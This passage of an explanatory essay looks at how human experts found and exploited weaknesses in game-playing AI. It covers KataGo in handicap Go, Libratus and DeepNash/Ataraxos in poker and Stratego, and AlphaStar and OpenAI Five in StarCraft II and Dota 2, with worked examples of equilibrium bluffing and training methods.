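Live in the Future quotes Shin as telling the Korea Economic Daily, which hosted the match, that "AI's weakness is that it is too perfect". He meant that, unlike a strong human player giving a handicap, KataGo does not gamble when it is losing. Sound moves alone won't recover 18 points from a careful opponent, so the human player complicates the position and waits for mistakes.

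KataGo's training explains why it rarely does this. It learned mostly from games between equal opponents, and its search predicts the replies of a player like itself. Suppose it is 18 points behind and can choose between a solid move and a trap. The solid move leaves the deficit unchanged. The trap costs 2 points if the opponent answers correctly and wins back 20 if not. A copy of KataGo would find the answer 99% of the time, so the trap would change the score on average by

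0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × 20 = −1.78

A person who misses the answer one time in five makes the same trap worth

0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 20 = +2.4

The search uses something close to the first calculation, so it plays the solid move and goes on losing slowly.

AlphaGo had the opposite fault in its fourth game against Lee Sedol, where it gambled badly once it was behind. KataGo's search rewards points as well as winning, which keeps its moves sensible in a lost position and makes it a better teacher. But setting a good trap requires knowing which replies people overlook, and a program can't learn that by playing only against opponents of equal strength.

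KataGo's developers have partly dealt with this. Morse explains to Lantz that some of its training games gave one side many more visits than the other, for instance 800 against 50. The side with more visits learned to play aggressive moves that its opponent could not search deeply enough to refute. KataGo plays as though it has this advantage when the handicap setting is on. But the weaker player in those games was still a version of KataGo with little search, which doesn't necessarily overlook the same things as a person with five hours to think.

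More of this training could make a large difference, as it did in chess. Grandmasters could usually beat ordinary engines that started the game without a knight. A version of Leela Chess Zero trained for such games now beats grandmasters from the same start by setting traps that work on people. With similar training, KataGo might overcome the two-stone handicap that was enough for Shin in 2026.

### How large is the gap?

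Many people who follow computer Go were surprised that two stones were enough. At 512 visits per move, KataGo is estimated to be over 600 Elo points stronger than the best human player, which means it would win about 97% of even games between them. This suggested to some people that the handicap should be three stones or more.

However, a large Elo lead can correspond to a small handicap. Suppose KataGo outplays Shin by an average of 15 points per game, with a standard deviation of 8. If the variation follows a bell curve, KataGo wins 97% of even games, but if Shin starts with 18.5 points, he wins 67%. These numbers are invented, but they fit both the Elo estimate and the match result. A program that is reliably a little better on each move hardly ever loses, though it may win by only a modest number of points. The number of stones any program could give is also limited, and an old saying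 among players holds that a top professional would need only three against God.

Live in the Future calculates the gap between Shin and KataGo directly from the scores and gets about 13.5 points for the second game and 7 for the third. It concludes that the gap depends on Shin's style and shrank when he stopped fighting. Morse does the same calculation for the third game but doesn't believe the result, because a 7-point gap would mean that Shin could hold KataGo to a close game just by moving first without giving compensation.

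The subtraction fails because the lead changes how people play. Shin could give up a point or two to end a dangerous fight, or avoid it altogether. In an even game, he would fall behind if he kept doing that, so he would have to enter the complicated positions where KataGo gains most. The gap in an even game is therefore probably larger than 7 points.

Shin won partly because human players have improved. He learned to play the flying dagger without losing much by studying with engines for years. Live in the Future claims that he won by abandoning engine-like play, which is hard to reconcile with his use of that opening. Shin said, more specifically, that copying the AI's moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses, so the style he gave up was one that he couldn't support without calculation as good as KataGo's. The match can't show how much he or anyone else has improved since 2016,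 because no top player had played an official match against KataGo on these terms before.

Morse goes further and argues that Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage is its judgement. Shin could read several lines to the end but couldn't tell whether they left him 7, 8 or 9 points ahead. Most people would expect the opposite from a computer, but Morse's claim rests on one teacher's impression, and Shin lost the first game in a fight.

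KataGo's short thinking time probably mattered less than its lack of handicap training. With four graphics cards, it can examine tens of thousands of positions in 20 seconds, far more than the 512 visits used for the Elo estimate. Shin's long thinking time may have been more important. Professionals who play FineArt have a minute per move and little at stake, while Shin had five hours and was playing for 250 million won (about 170,000 US dollars) and a car.

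Luck could also have decided the match. If Shin's true chance in each game were 10%, the professionals' usual rate against FineArt, he would win at least two games out of three about 3% of the time. At 20%, he would do so about 10% of the time. Two wins in three games are statistically compatible with any chance from about 9% to 99%. So he probably did better than professionals usually do against FineArt, but the match doesn't show that with a two-stone handicap he is KataGo's equal, let alone stronger.

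Some coverage made the result sound much bigger than it was. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out the handicap. Nobody has shown that a person can win an even match against a program like KataGo by ordinary play. Lee Sedol's single win in 2016 came against a much weaker program, and Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a later AlphaGo in 2017. After beating KataGo, Shin said that winning on even terms is currently impossible.

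The sponsors intend to hold the match every year. Morse expects that in 2027 they may keep the two stones but turn on KataGo's handicap setting and let the program compute during Shin's turns. If Shin then loses, nobody will know which change was responsible. Practice games that change one setting at a time would be less exciting to watch, but they would separate the two effects.

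## Poker and Stratego: experts looking for weaknesses in bluffing programs

In Go, both players see the whole board, so the best move stays good even if the opponent knows it is coming. Poker players hide their cards, and a predictable player gives them away. Opponents learn to fold against someone who bets only with strong cards and to call someone who bets with everything. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, point out that the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it. A good strategy therefore has to mix its actions at random, in the right proportions. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, some mixture never loses on average to anyone. The programs in this section aim for that mixture, whereas KataGo's training did not guarantee an unbeatable strategy in practice.

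### A bluff in numbers

Suppose Ann and Ben each put one chip into the pot. Ann draws an ace or a queen with equal chance, Ben always holds a king, and the higher card wins. After seeing her card, Ann can bet two more chips. Ben then calls, by adding two chips of his own, or folds and gives up the pot. If Ann doesn't bet, they compare cards straight away. Ann should always bet with the ace, so her real decision is how often to bluff with the queen. Her average winnings per hand, in chips, are:

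| Ann bluffs with the queen | Ben always calls | Ben always folds |
|---|---|---|
| Never | +1 | 0 |
| Half the time | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Always | 0 | +1 |

If Ann bluffs half the time, she wins half a chip per hand on average whatever Ben does, even if he knows her strategy. Ben can limit her to half a chip by calling half of her bets. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Ann has the better seat, so in a fair match they would swap seats after each hand. Someone who plays the equilibrium in both seats wins at least half a chip per hand on average in Ann's seat and loses at most half a chip in Ben's, so they can't lose on average, although bad luck can still make them lose on a particular evening.

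The right amount of bluffing depends on the size of the bet. If the bet is s times the pot, Ben risks s chips to win 1 + s for every chip in the pot, and he is indifferent between calling and folding when

share of bets that are bluffs = s / (1 + 2s)

This fraction is a third for a bet the size of the pot, 8% for a bet of a tenth of the pot, and 49% for a bet of twenty times the pot. The mathematician John von Neumann found the same kind of rule for his own simplified version of poker, according to a magazine extract in New Savanna's *It seems that AI has solved poker* (2022). Under this rule, players bet large with their best hands and with a set percentage of their worst.

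The example also shows why the kind of tree search used in Go fails here. When Ann bets with an ace, Ben's best reply depends on what she would have done with a queen. A program therefore can't work out the best play in one situation without considering others that never arose.

### Regret minimisation

Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, learned by playing simulated hands against itself, using a method called regret minimisation. For each action at every decision, the program kept a running total, called regret, of how much more that action would have earned than the program's current mixture of actions earned on average. It then chose actions with higher regret more often.

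With Ann's queen, the program starts by bluffing half the time. If Ben folds, a bluff earns 1, giving up earns −1, and the mixture averages 0. The regrets are now +1 for bluffing and −1 for giving up, so the program bluffs every time. If Ben then calls, bluffing earns −3, while giving up would have earned −1, which is 2 better. Both regrets are now +1, so the program goes back to bluffing half the time. Its strategy keeps swinging as Ben adjusts. But when two regret minimisers play each other, the average of all their past strategies approaches an equilibrium, as Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

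Regret minimisation is a close relative of reinforcement learning, and Nautilus calls it that. The main difference is that it also counts what the untried actions would have earned. Sandholm told Fortune (2017) that the algorithm gets only the rules, and that the strategy it produces includes bluffing.

For a small enough game, the result comes very close to a true equilibrium. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) used a version of the method to essentially solve two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹³ decision points. Without fixed bet sizes, the game has 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so Brown and Sandholm had Libratus solve a simplified version. This version allowed only certain bets and treated similar hands as identical in the later betting rounds. During play, Libratus worked out those later rounds again in more detail.

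### Four professionals and a moving target

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em over 20 days at a Pittsburgh casino. Its opponents were Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in this form of poker. Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon. That is about $15 per hand, or 14.7% of the larger forced bet. If the hands were independent, luck alone would be very unlikely to produce a margin this large (p = 0.0002). Libratus also beat each of the four individually.

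The professionals studied the day's hands together every night to find weaknesses in Libratus, even though part of their $200,000 prize depended on who did best among them, which gave each a reason to keep discoveries private. After six days they had cut Libratus's lead to $50,000. They then decided to re-raise every hand by a particular amount, which none of them would have tried online. Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) reports that the plan backfired, though Les and Kim also blamed bad luck. The four also lacked the statistical displays they rely on online, so they often couldn't tell whether Libratus had changed its play.

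Each night, a supercomputer repaired parts of the program's strategy. According to Carnegie Mellon's announcement, an algorithm found the holes the professionals had exploited and patched the top three. In Brown and Sandholm's more modest account, the program looked for opening-round bet sizes that the professionals used often and that were far from any size it had already solved. It had been treating each of those bets as the nearest size it had solved. Overnight, it calculated a proper reply to some of them and added it to the strategy. This method did not require evidence that a bet had been hurting the program.

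Kim said the players were "one step behind Libratus every day" (quoted in Aupperlee, *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*). A supposed weakness either did not exist or was gone by the next morning. The match was therefore a good test of Libratus with its repairs, but a weaker test of its initial strategy. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, says the players occasionally found parts of the game where Libratus performed badly. If Brown and Sandholm had left the strategy fixed, as KataGo's parameters were against its adversary, the professionals might have gained more from those discoveries.

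### What players made of its bets

The range of Libratus's bets impressed the professionals most. Sandholm told Engadget that they ran from 10% of the pot to twenty times the pot, sizes that poker books called mistakes. Kim, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*, said people usually use one or two sizes in a situation while Libratus mixed "maybe 10 or 15". McAulay put the number at three to five. These numbers are impressions, but the players agreed on why mixing sizes is hard. Each size needs its own proportion of bluffs, and a person has to keep them all right at once. The four professionals doubted that they could copy it.

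Human betting has nevertheless moved in this direction. Slashdot's *How AI Conquered Poker*, quoting a New York Times Magazine article, describes how the professional Jason Koon rebuilt his play with a solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium strategies for positions the user enters. He now sometimes bets a tenth of the pot and sometimes two or three times the pot. Libratus was probably not the main cause, because players were already studying with computers when it won. Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI* reports Les saying in early 2017 that re-raises before the shared cards appear were already often 50% larger than they used to be. A solver also lets players examine their own positions at home, which a match against Libratus did not.

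### Stratego

In two-player hold'em, an opponent can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards. In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces on a board, and the opponent can see where the pieces are but not which is which. When two pieces meet, both are revealed and the weaker one usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag. Each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, far too many for the calculations Libratus made during play.

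DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) did without search and learned a policy by self-play. Ordinary self-play tends to go round in circles in such games, as the program did with Ann's queen. Regret minimisation gets round this by averaging past strategies, but averaging is expensive or inaccurate with neural networks. Perolat and colleagues instead changed the reward. For each action a, the player receives

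reward − η × log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

where π is the current policy, π_ref is a reference policy and η sets the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.2, raising an action's probability to 90% when the reference gives it 50% costs about 0.12 each time the player takes it. (The opponent's penalty counts as a gain, which keeps the game zero-sum.) The penalty damps the swings until the policy settles. That policy then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In small games, this provably leads to an equilibrium.

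DeepNash learned to bluff without being taught to. In one game it chased a strong piece with a Scout, one of the weakest. The Spy is the only piece that can defeat the highest-ranking piece by attacking it. The opponent evidently mistook the Scout for the highest-ranking piece, attacked it with the Spy, and lost the Spy. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place there.

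*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that this result overstated DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents had no reason to probe for weaknesses because they didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, but these objections are sound. Google DeepMind (2022) had written that a perfectly unexploitable Stratego player would win at least 50% of the time. The 19–9 record is compatible with that, but DeepNash played too few games against each top player to show whether any of them had a method for beating it.

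Their own program, Ataraxos, faced a much harder test in 2025, when it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to prepare between games, and earned a bonus for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had helped to test DeepNash, thought it a large handicap for the program that only Niemeijer could adapt. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

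Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, while Sokota and colleagues estimate $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Ataraxos also learned from about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash. It makes large policy changes early in training, under a strong penalty like DeepNash's, and smaller changes later as the penalty weakens. It also searches, using a second network to guess the hidden pieces. It plays out each candidate move against many such guesses and uses the results to adjust the probabilities of its moves.

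The adjustment must stay small. When the researchers removed the penalty for departing from the trained policy, the search lowered Ataraxos's rating from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it reached without search. The unrestrained search found moves that worked against the program's own policy but failed against other opponents. A Go program's search also assumes an opponent like itself, but in Stratego relying on that assumption hurts play even in ordinary games.

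Players noticed that Ataraxos often puts its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and that its movements reveal little about its pieces. It rarely uses some familiar bluffs but tries others that people consider far too risky. When it is behind, it stalls and harasses its opponent in ways some players find rude. It also seemed "preternaturally lucky", with the right pieces always in the right places, which is how well-judged gambles would look to someone who can't see the odds.

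Niemeijer had another chance to learn in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces each. He lost 26–21 with three draws to a version without search, then 31–14 with five draws to the full program, even after seeing 50 games of similar play. In Generals.io, another strategy game with hidden information, an agent has since beaten the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes the agent, which was trained for a week on four graphics processors.

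These matches are good evidence that experts can't easily find a weakness in Ataraxos by playing it, but weaker evidence that it has none, since years of public play had not exposed KataGo's ring weakness.

### Opponents that adapt

Libratus mostly did not try to exploit its opponents' mistakes, because a program that leaves the equilibrium to do so becomes exploitable itself. Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, show how this happens with learners that do adapt. Their game has two players with two actions each, and at equilibrium each player chooses one action a third of the time and the other two thirds. Both would then earn the same. The action that can earn the most, 100 points, is the one to choose more often in one role and less often in the other, so the player in the second role has to resist favoring it.

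The researchers used three learning algorithms. Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, repeats choices that have earned rewards. Fictitious play counts the opponent's past choices and plays the best reply to their frequencies. The influence model also estimates how its own choices will change what the opponent does next. When two copies of the same algorithm met, the one in the favoured role earned more. The player in the tempted role came out ahead only with a much more sophisticated algorithm than its opponent's.

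People did much the same. Among 64 people playing each other for 100 rounds at a time, those in the tempted role chose the tempting action 48% of the time at first and 45% later, instead of 33%. Only 15% of them outscored their favoured opponents, who profited because they could predict this bias. Tempted players whose choices better fitted a sophisticated model came closer to the equilibrium, and their opponents earned less. The researchers inferred sophistication from the same choices that produced the scores, so part of that relationship may result from the method.

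Another 76 people played against fictitious play and the influence model. In the favoured role, they earned more against fictitious play. This makes sense because a person can repeat one action until the program expects it and then switch. In the tempted role, they scored the same against both programs. A sophisticated learner is therefore harder to exploit, though this depends on the role. A fixed equilibrium mixture can't be exploited this way because it doesn't respond to the opponent's past choices.

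### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee holds only for an exact equilibrium, which Libratus, DeepNash and Ataraxos approximate. Nobody can calculate how exploitable they are in the full games, but Brown and Sandholm could do so in smaller versions of poker. In one version, a program that treated an unfamiliar bet as the nearest familiar size could lose 1.465 forced bets per hand to a perfect opponent. Libratus's method of working out a fresh reply reduced this to 0.119. Brown and Sandholm also proved that the method increases exploitability by at most twice the error in its estimates of the opponent's prospects, but nobody knows how large that error is in the full game.

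Results against other programs can even be misleading. Removing a strategy's rarest actions tends to help against opponents that don't adjust, according to Brown and Sandholm, but it makes the strategy more predictable and so more exploitable.

With three or more players, even an exact equilibrium offers no such protection. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two takes a chip from each. If all three choose at random, nobody can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. But if one opponent always chooses heads and the other always chooses tails, a third player who still chooses at random will match one of them and lose a chip every round. This can happen without the opponents agreeing to it. *A New A.I. Is Running the Table Against Poker Pros* (Kahn, 2019) reports that Pluribus, a later Carnegie Mellon program, beat professionals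 at six-player hold'em over 10,000 hands, but no theorem guarantees that it would keep winning against other opponents.

Equilibrium play can also win less than it could against an opponent who makes mistakes. In real poker it profits from many mistakes without the player having to look for them, such as when an opponent pays to continue with a hopeless hand, but it doesn't take full advantage of others. If Ben calls every bet, Ann's equilibrium strategy still earns her half a chip per hand, but she could earn a whole chip by never bluffing. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It* describes the same choice for a professional who notices that an opponent bets too much with mediocre hands. Departing from the equilibrium earns more as long as the opponent keeps making the mistake. If Ben realises that Ann has stopped bluffing and starts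 to fold, her average winnings drop to zero.

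## StarCraft II and Dota 2: fair comparison and the players who found a way to win

Poker and Stratego players can stop to think, but StarCraft II and Dota 2 run continuously, so fast and accurate control helps players win. A program could therefore beat a professional through better strategy or just through faster control. The best-known agents for both games date from 2019.

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which pay for buildings, fighting units and new technology. Each player commands one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to send scouts to find out what the opponent is building. They also have to run an economy while controlling their units, sometimes hundreds at once. A player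 loses when all their buildings are destroyed, and games usually last about ten minutes.

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, chosen from more than a hundred with different abilities, and the heroes grow stronger by earning gold and experience. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along three lanes towards the enemy base, attacking whatever they meet. A team wins by destroying a building there called the Ancient. Most of the map is hidden here too. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the benefits of some decisions appear only much later.

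### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's StarCraft agent, AlphaStar, began by imitating people. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that the final version learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players.

AlphaStar, unlike AlphaZero, depended on human games. In a smaller experiment, training without human data gave an Elo rating of 149, below the 418 of the easiest opponent built into the game, while making full use of the data gave 1,540. Human data matters because a new strategy usually fails at first. An agent that fights well with ground units will lose games when it starts building aircraft it can't yet control, and the losses push it back to ground units before it has learned. Imitating human play gave AlphaStar a basic command of many strategies,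 and a penalty for straying too far from that play helped preserve them.

Reinforcement learning then improved the agent, but with self-play alone it forgot how to beat some of its past versions. In another small experiment, an agent trained only against its current self won, on average, 46% of games against the past version it found hardest to beat. Agents that also trained against past versions won about 70%. Vinyals and colleagues therefore built a league of opponents. Its main agents were trained to beat everyone, "main exploiters" to find weaknesses in the main agents, and "league exploiters" to find strategies that nobody in the league could beat. When a main exploiter won more than 70% of its games against all the main agents, a fixed copy of it joined the league and the exploiter restarted from the imitated policy.

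A main agent played half its games against opponents from the league's past, choosing each with a probability proportional to

(1 − w)^p

where w is the share of games the agent wins against that opponent and p controls how strongly it concentrates on difficult ones. Suppose p is 2 and there are three opponents, which the agent beats 50%, 90% and 100% of the time. Their weights are 0.25, 0.01 and 0, so the first gets 96% of the games. A single opponent with a good trick can take up most of the training until the main agent learns to answer it. KataGo's training had nothing like this, and its misjudgement of rings survived until outside researchers trained an adversarial policy.

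Adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824 in the smaller experiments. The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. It contained many cycles in which A usually beat B, B beat C and C beat A. About three million of these included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 involved main agents alone. The main agents had become much harder to beat with a single specialised strategy, at least for other members of the league.

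### The matches with TLO and MaNa

An earlier version of AlphaStar played two professionals in December 2018. Dario "TLO" Wünsch normally plays Zerg, but these agents had been trained only for Protoss games on one map, so he played Protoss and lost 5–0. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), also lost 5–0.

According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on a StarCraft community site, the players met several agents from the league that favoured different units, so a weakness MaNa found in one game might not have existed in the next. The games were therefore a good test of how well AlphaStar played against someone new to it, but not of whether an expert could learn to beat it.

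MaNa beat AlphaStar in a live exhibition game in January 2019, and Synced (2019) reported that he quickly spotted a weakness in its play. He flew a transport carrying a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base, attacked, left when its army came back to defend, and then did it again. AlphaStar kept turning its whole army round, which delayed its attack and gave MaNa time to build a stronger force. A human opponent would probably have left some defenders at home after the second visit.

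This agent was a prototype that had trained for only seven days, and unlike the earlier agents, it had to move a camera around the map. MaNa had also played AlphaStar five times by then. Any of these factors could have contributed to his win, and one game isn't enough to tell which did.

### Speed, precision and sight

DeepMind first gave AlphaStar's average speed as 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, which made the agent look slower than both. Five days later, DeepMind added that keys that rapidly repeat an action had inflated TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's effective speed in bursts was sometimes higher than either player's. A few seconds can decide a fight, so burst speed matters more than the average. People also waste clicks and miss their targets, whereas an agent can give a different precise order at every step.

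In one game that Synced describes, MaNa and AlphaStar had similar resources, but AlphaStar pulled ahead by controlling its Stalkers better. Stalkers can teleport a short distance, so a player who moves each damaged one out of danger just in time can win a fight between equal armies. Viewers thought the attack was bizarre. It worked with AlphaStar's control, but a person who copied it might have lost the Stalkers.

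AlphaStar also saw details of every visible unit on the map at once. The fog still hid enemy units from it, but MaNa had to choose where to point his camera and could miss an attack elsewhere. DeepMind worked with TLO to set new limits before testing AlphaStar again:

| | December 2018 matches | Final version, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | Details of all visible units on the map | Full details only inside a movable camera window |
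| Actions | Looser limits, with bursts sometimes faster than the professionals' | At most 22 in five seconds, including camera moves |
| Delay | About 350 milliseconds on average | About 110 milliseconds to act, plus the wait until the next observation |
| Games | Protoss only, one map | All three races, four maps |

The final agent decided when to look at the game again, waiting 370 milliseconds on average. If something unexpected happened at a random moment during the wait, the agent responded about 295 milliseconds later on average (half the wait plus the 110-millisecond delay), which is roughly human speed. The agent averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute, depending on its race, and people averaged between 234 and 317.

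AlphaStar could still select units anywhere on the map and read exact values that a person has to remember or infer, such as how soon an enemy could fire again. TLO thought it made little use of these extra abilities because it had learned from human play. He judged the conditions very fair, and noticed that the agent sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places. He was also a co-author of the paper, so his approval wasn't independent.

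The final agent then played anonymously on the game's European server and reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. That put it above 99.8% of ranked players. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* places it in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players, which would mean roughly 135 people were at its level or above.

TLO's rating was 6,336. On this server, the chance that the higher-rated player wins is about Φ(d/568), where d is the rating difference and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. By this formula, TLO would win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent and 81% against the Zerg agent. AlphaStar had therefore reached the level of a good professional under these limits, but it wasn't superhuman.

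### Strategy apart from mechanics

DeepMind argued in January that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions, citing a version with the camera that was nearly as strong in the company's internal ratings. Those ratings came mostly from games between agents, and the camera prototype then lost to MaNa. The later tests under tighter limits are better evidence of strategic skill, though they involved a different agent.

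Vinyals and colleagues also varied the limit on actions. Agents got worse when the limit was much lower, but also when it was higher. The researchers suggest that faster agents may have spent their training refining unit control instead of exploring strategies. If so, removing mechanical limits can weaken an agent's strategy as well as make the match unfair.

Experts mostly praised the final version's judgement. TLO thought it was very good at assessing its position and knowing when to fight. He also thought its control was excellent, though a person could in theory match it. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional, said it had the speed of the best players but a style entirely its own, and wondered how much of the game professionals had explored. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. DeepMind published these comments in its October announcement, also called *AlphaStar*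 (2019), so the company chose which ones readers saw.

Strategy and mechanics can't be separated completely, because the best plan depends on what the player can carry out. An army of Stalkers may be the right choice for AlphaStar but a poor one for a person. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) go further and argue that no contest between a person and a program can be completely fair. They compare the two sides' practice, recorded knowledge, computing power, emotions and common sense, as well as what each can see and do, and argue that a completely fair opponent would have to be practically a human being.

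This is right, but a fair test needn't make the two sides identical. Someone testing whether an agent has found a useful strategy can limit it to human speed, while someone who wants to use it to control machines may want it to be as fast as possible. Canaan and colleagues accept that an advantage that is unfair in a game can be useful elsewhere.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, learned without data from human games. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a separate copy of the same network to control each of the team's five heroes. The agent played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past versions. Winning a long game is a rare reward, so the researchers also rewarded the agent for things like collecting resources.

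They had to decide how much of a hero's reward to share with its teammates. If hero i earns ρᵢ, and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 2. With τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 7.6 and each of the others 0.6. With τ = 1, everyone receives 2. Training began with a low τ because that makes it clearer which hero's actions earned the reward. It raised τ later so that the heroes would play for the team.

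OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, Dota 2's main tournament, in August 2018. After that it trained for much longer and won all 12 of its recorded games against four professional teams. The last two, on 13 April 2019, were against OG, the reigning world champions. OG was only 11th in one world ranking at the time (Irpan, 2019), but OpenAI Five's other wins make a fluke unlikely.

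The game was still restricted to 17 of the 117 heroes, and some items that let a player control several units were missing. OpenAI (2019) had tried 25 heroes, but the agent did not learn the new ones quickly enough. With 17, a program could calculate the agent's estimated chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible pairings of teams and use these estimates to choose heroes. After OG's first choice in the first game, the estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. The estimates came from games between copies of the agent, so they may be wrong for games against people. The calculation would be much harder with all 117 heroes, and OG was used to a game with many more options.

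OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average. People typically take around 250 milliseconds to react in a laboratory, and probably longer in a game, where they may be looking elsewhere. The agent received about 16,000 values describing the game at each step, including the health of every visible unit, whereas a person has to click on units to see some of this information. All five heroes also had almost the same information at the same time. A Motherboard article quoted by Canaan and colleagues compared OpenAI Five to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy".

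Players admired some of the agent's decisions anyway. It would attack with a badly wounded hero when the risk was worth taking, and it used powerful abilities that people tend to save. According to *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), the former professional William "Blitz" Lee said that players now pretty much copied the agent's style. But in 2018 the researcher Mike Cook, cited by Canaan and colleagues, had warned that the agent's skill in team fights could make it look better at the rest of the game than it was.

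### The teams that won

OpenAI opened the agent to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019 to find out whether people could exploit it. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Players abandoned 3,140 of those games, some before the fighting started. Excluding these, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

The first human win came after 459 games, when Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, beat the bot. In all, 29 of the 3,193 teams won at least once, and one team won ten games in a row. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the 115 players who beat the bot had an average rating of 6,500. OpenAI puts a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile, so these were very good players.

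The team with ten straight wins avoided large fights. Its players spread out and attacked along different lanes, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2*. They killed enemy creeps before the creeps could reach their base, because buildings are much harder to destroy when the attackers have no creeps nearby. They used invisibility to hit buildings and escape. Once the agent's Ancient was exposed, they rushed it with items designed to damage buildings, and the agent was slow to defend.

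Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in Vice's *‘We Will Win:’ OpenAI’s ‘Dota 2’ Team Is Crushing Humans Online* that the teams that beat the agent never gave it "a fair fight". He attributed some of its weaknesses to the parts that people had programmed by hand, such as buying items and controlling the courier that delivers them. More training would not fix those weaknesses. But scripting can't explain all of the agent's weaknesses, because it had learned its own responses to invisible heroes and to attacks in several lanes.

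Self-play probably explains much of the rest. Early versions of OpenAI Five preferred large fights and often lost to teams that avoided them. Berner and colleagues noticed that the five heroes tended to stay together in one lane, so they penalised heroes for leaving their assigned lanes, though their tests suggest the penalty may not have been necessary. Later versions spread out more, but the agent had little practice against a team that split up for a whole game while using invisibility if few opponents in training did so. MaNa's harassment may have worked on AlphaStar for a similar reason.

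The players also used Reddit and Discord to share what they found, and because OpenAI had switched off the agent's learning, a tactic that worked on Friday still worked on Sunday. The winning streak shows what a good team could do with a whole community's findings, rather than what five people would discover alone in ten games.

After OG's defeat, its captain Johan "N0tail" Sundstein said his team would surely win at least one of five more games and would win very reliably if they could play 50. He thought the agent was bad at vision, the control of which parts of the map each team can see. The ten-game streak makes his prediction believable, though OG did not get to test it.

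Nobody found an easy trick that let weak players beat OpenAI Five, although visitors to The International in 2017 had found several against an earlier OpenAI agent for one-on-one games, according to Irpan. Even the 29 teams that beat OpenAI Five won only about a quarter of their games against it. People found a plan that avoided its strengths, but they still had to carry it out well for a whole game.

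### 45,000 years of practice

By April 2019, OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months. A professional who plays ten hours a day for ten years gets about 4.2 years of practice, less than a ten-thousandth as much. Each AlphaStar agent in the December matches had up to 200 years of practice, nearly 50 times the professional's total, after learning from human games. The public games against OpenAI Five totaled 10.7 years, roughly what it played in an hour of training.

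People needed far less practice to find a winning plan because they could reason about why they had lost. A team that loses every large fight can decide to stop fighting and discuss another way to destroy the Ancient. As in Go and chess, people could also draw on experience from elsewhere. The agent spent much of its training learning things people find easy, and its first versions walked aimlessly around the map.

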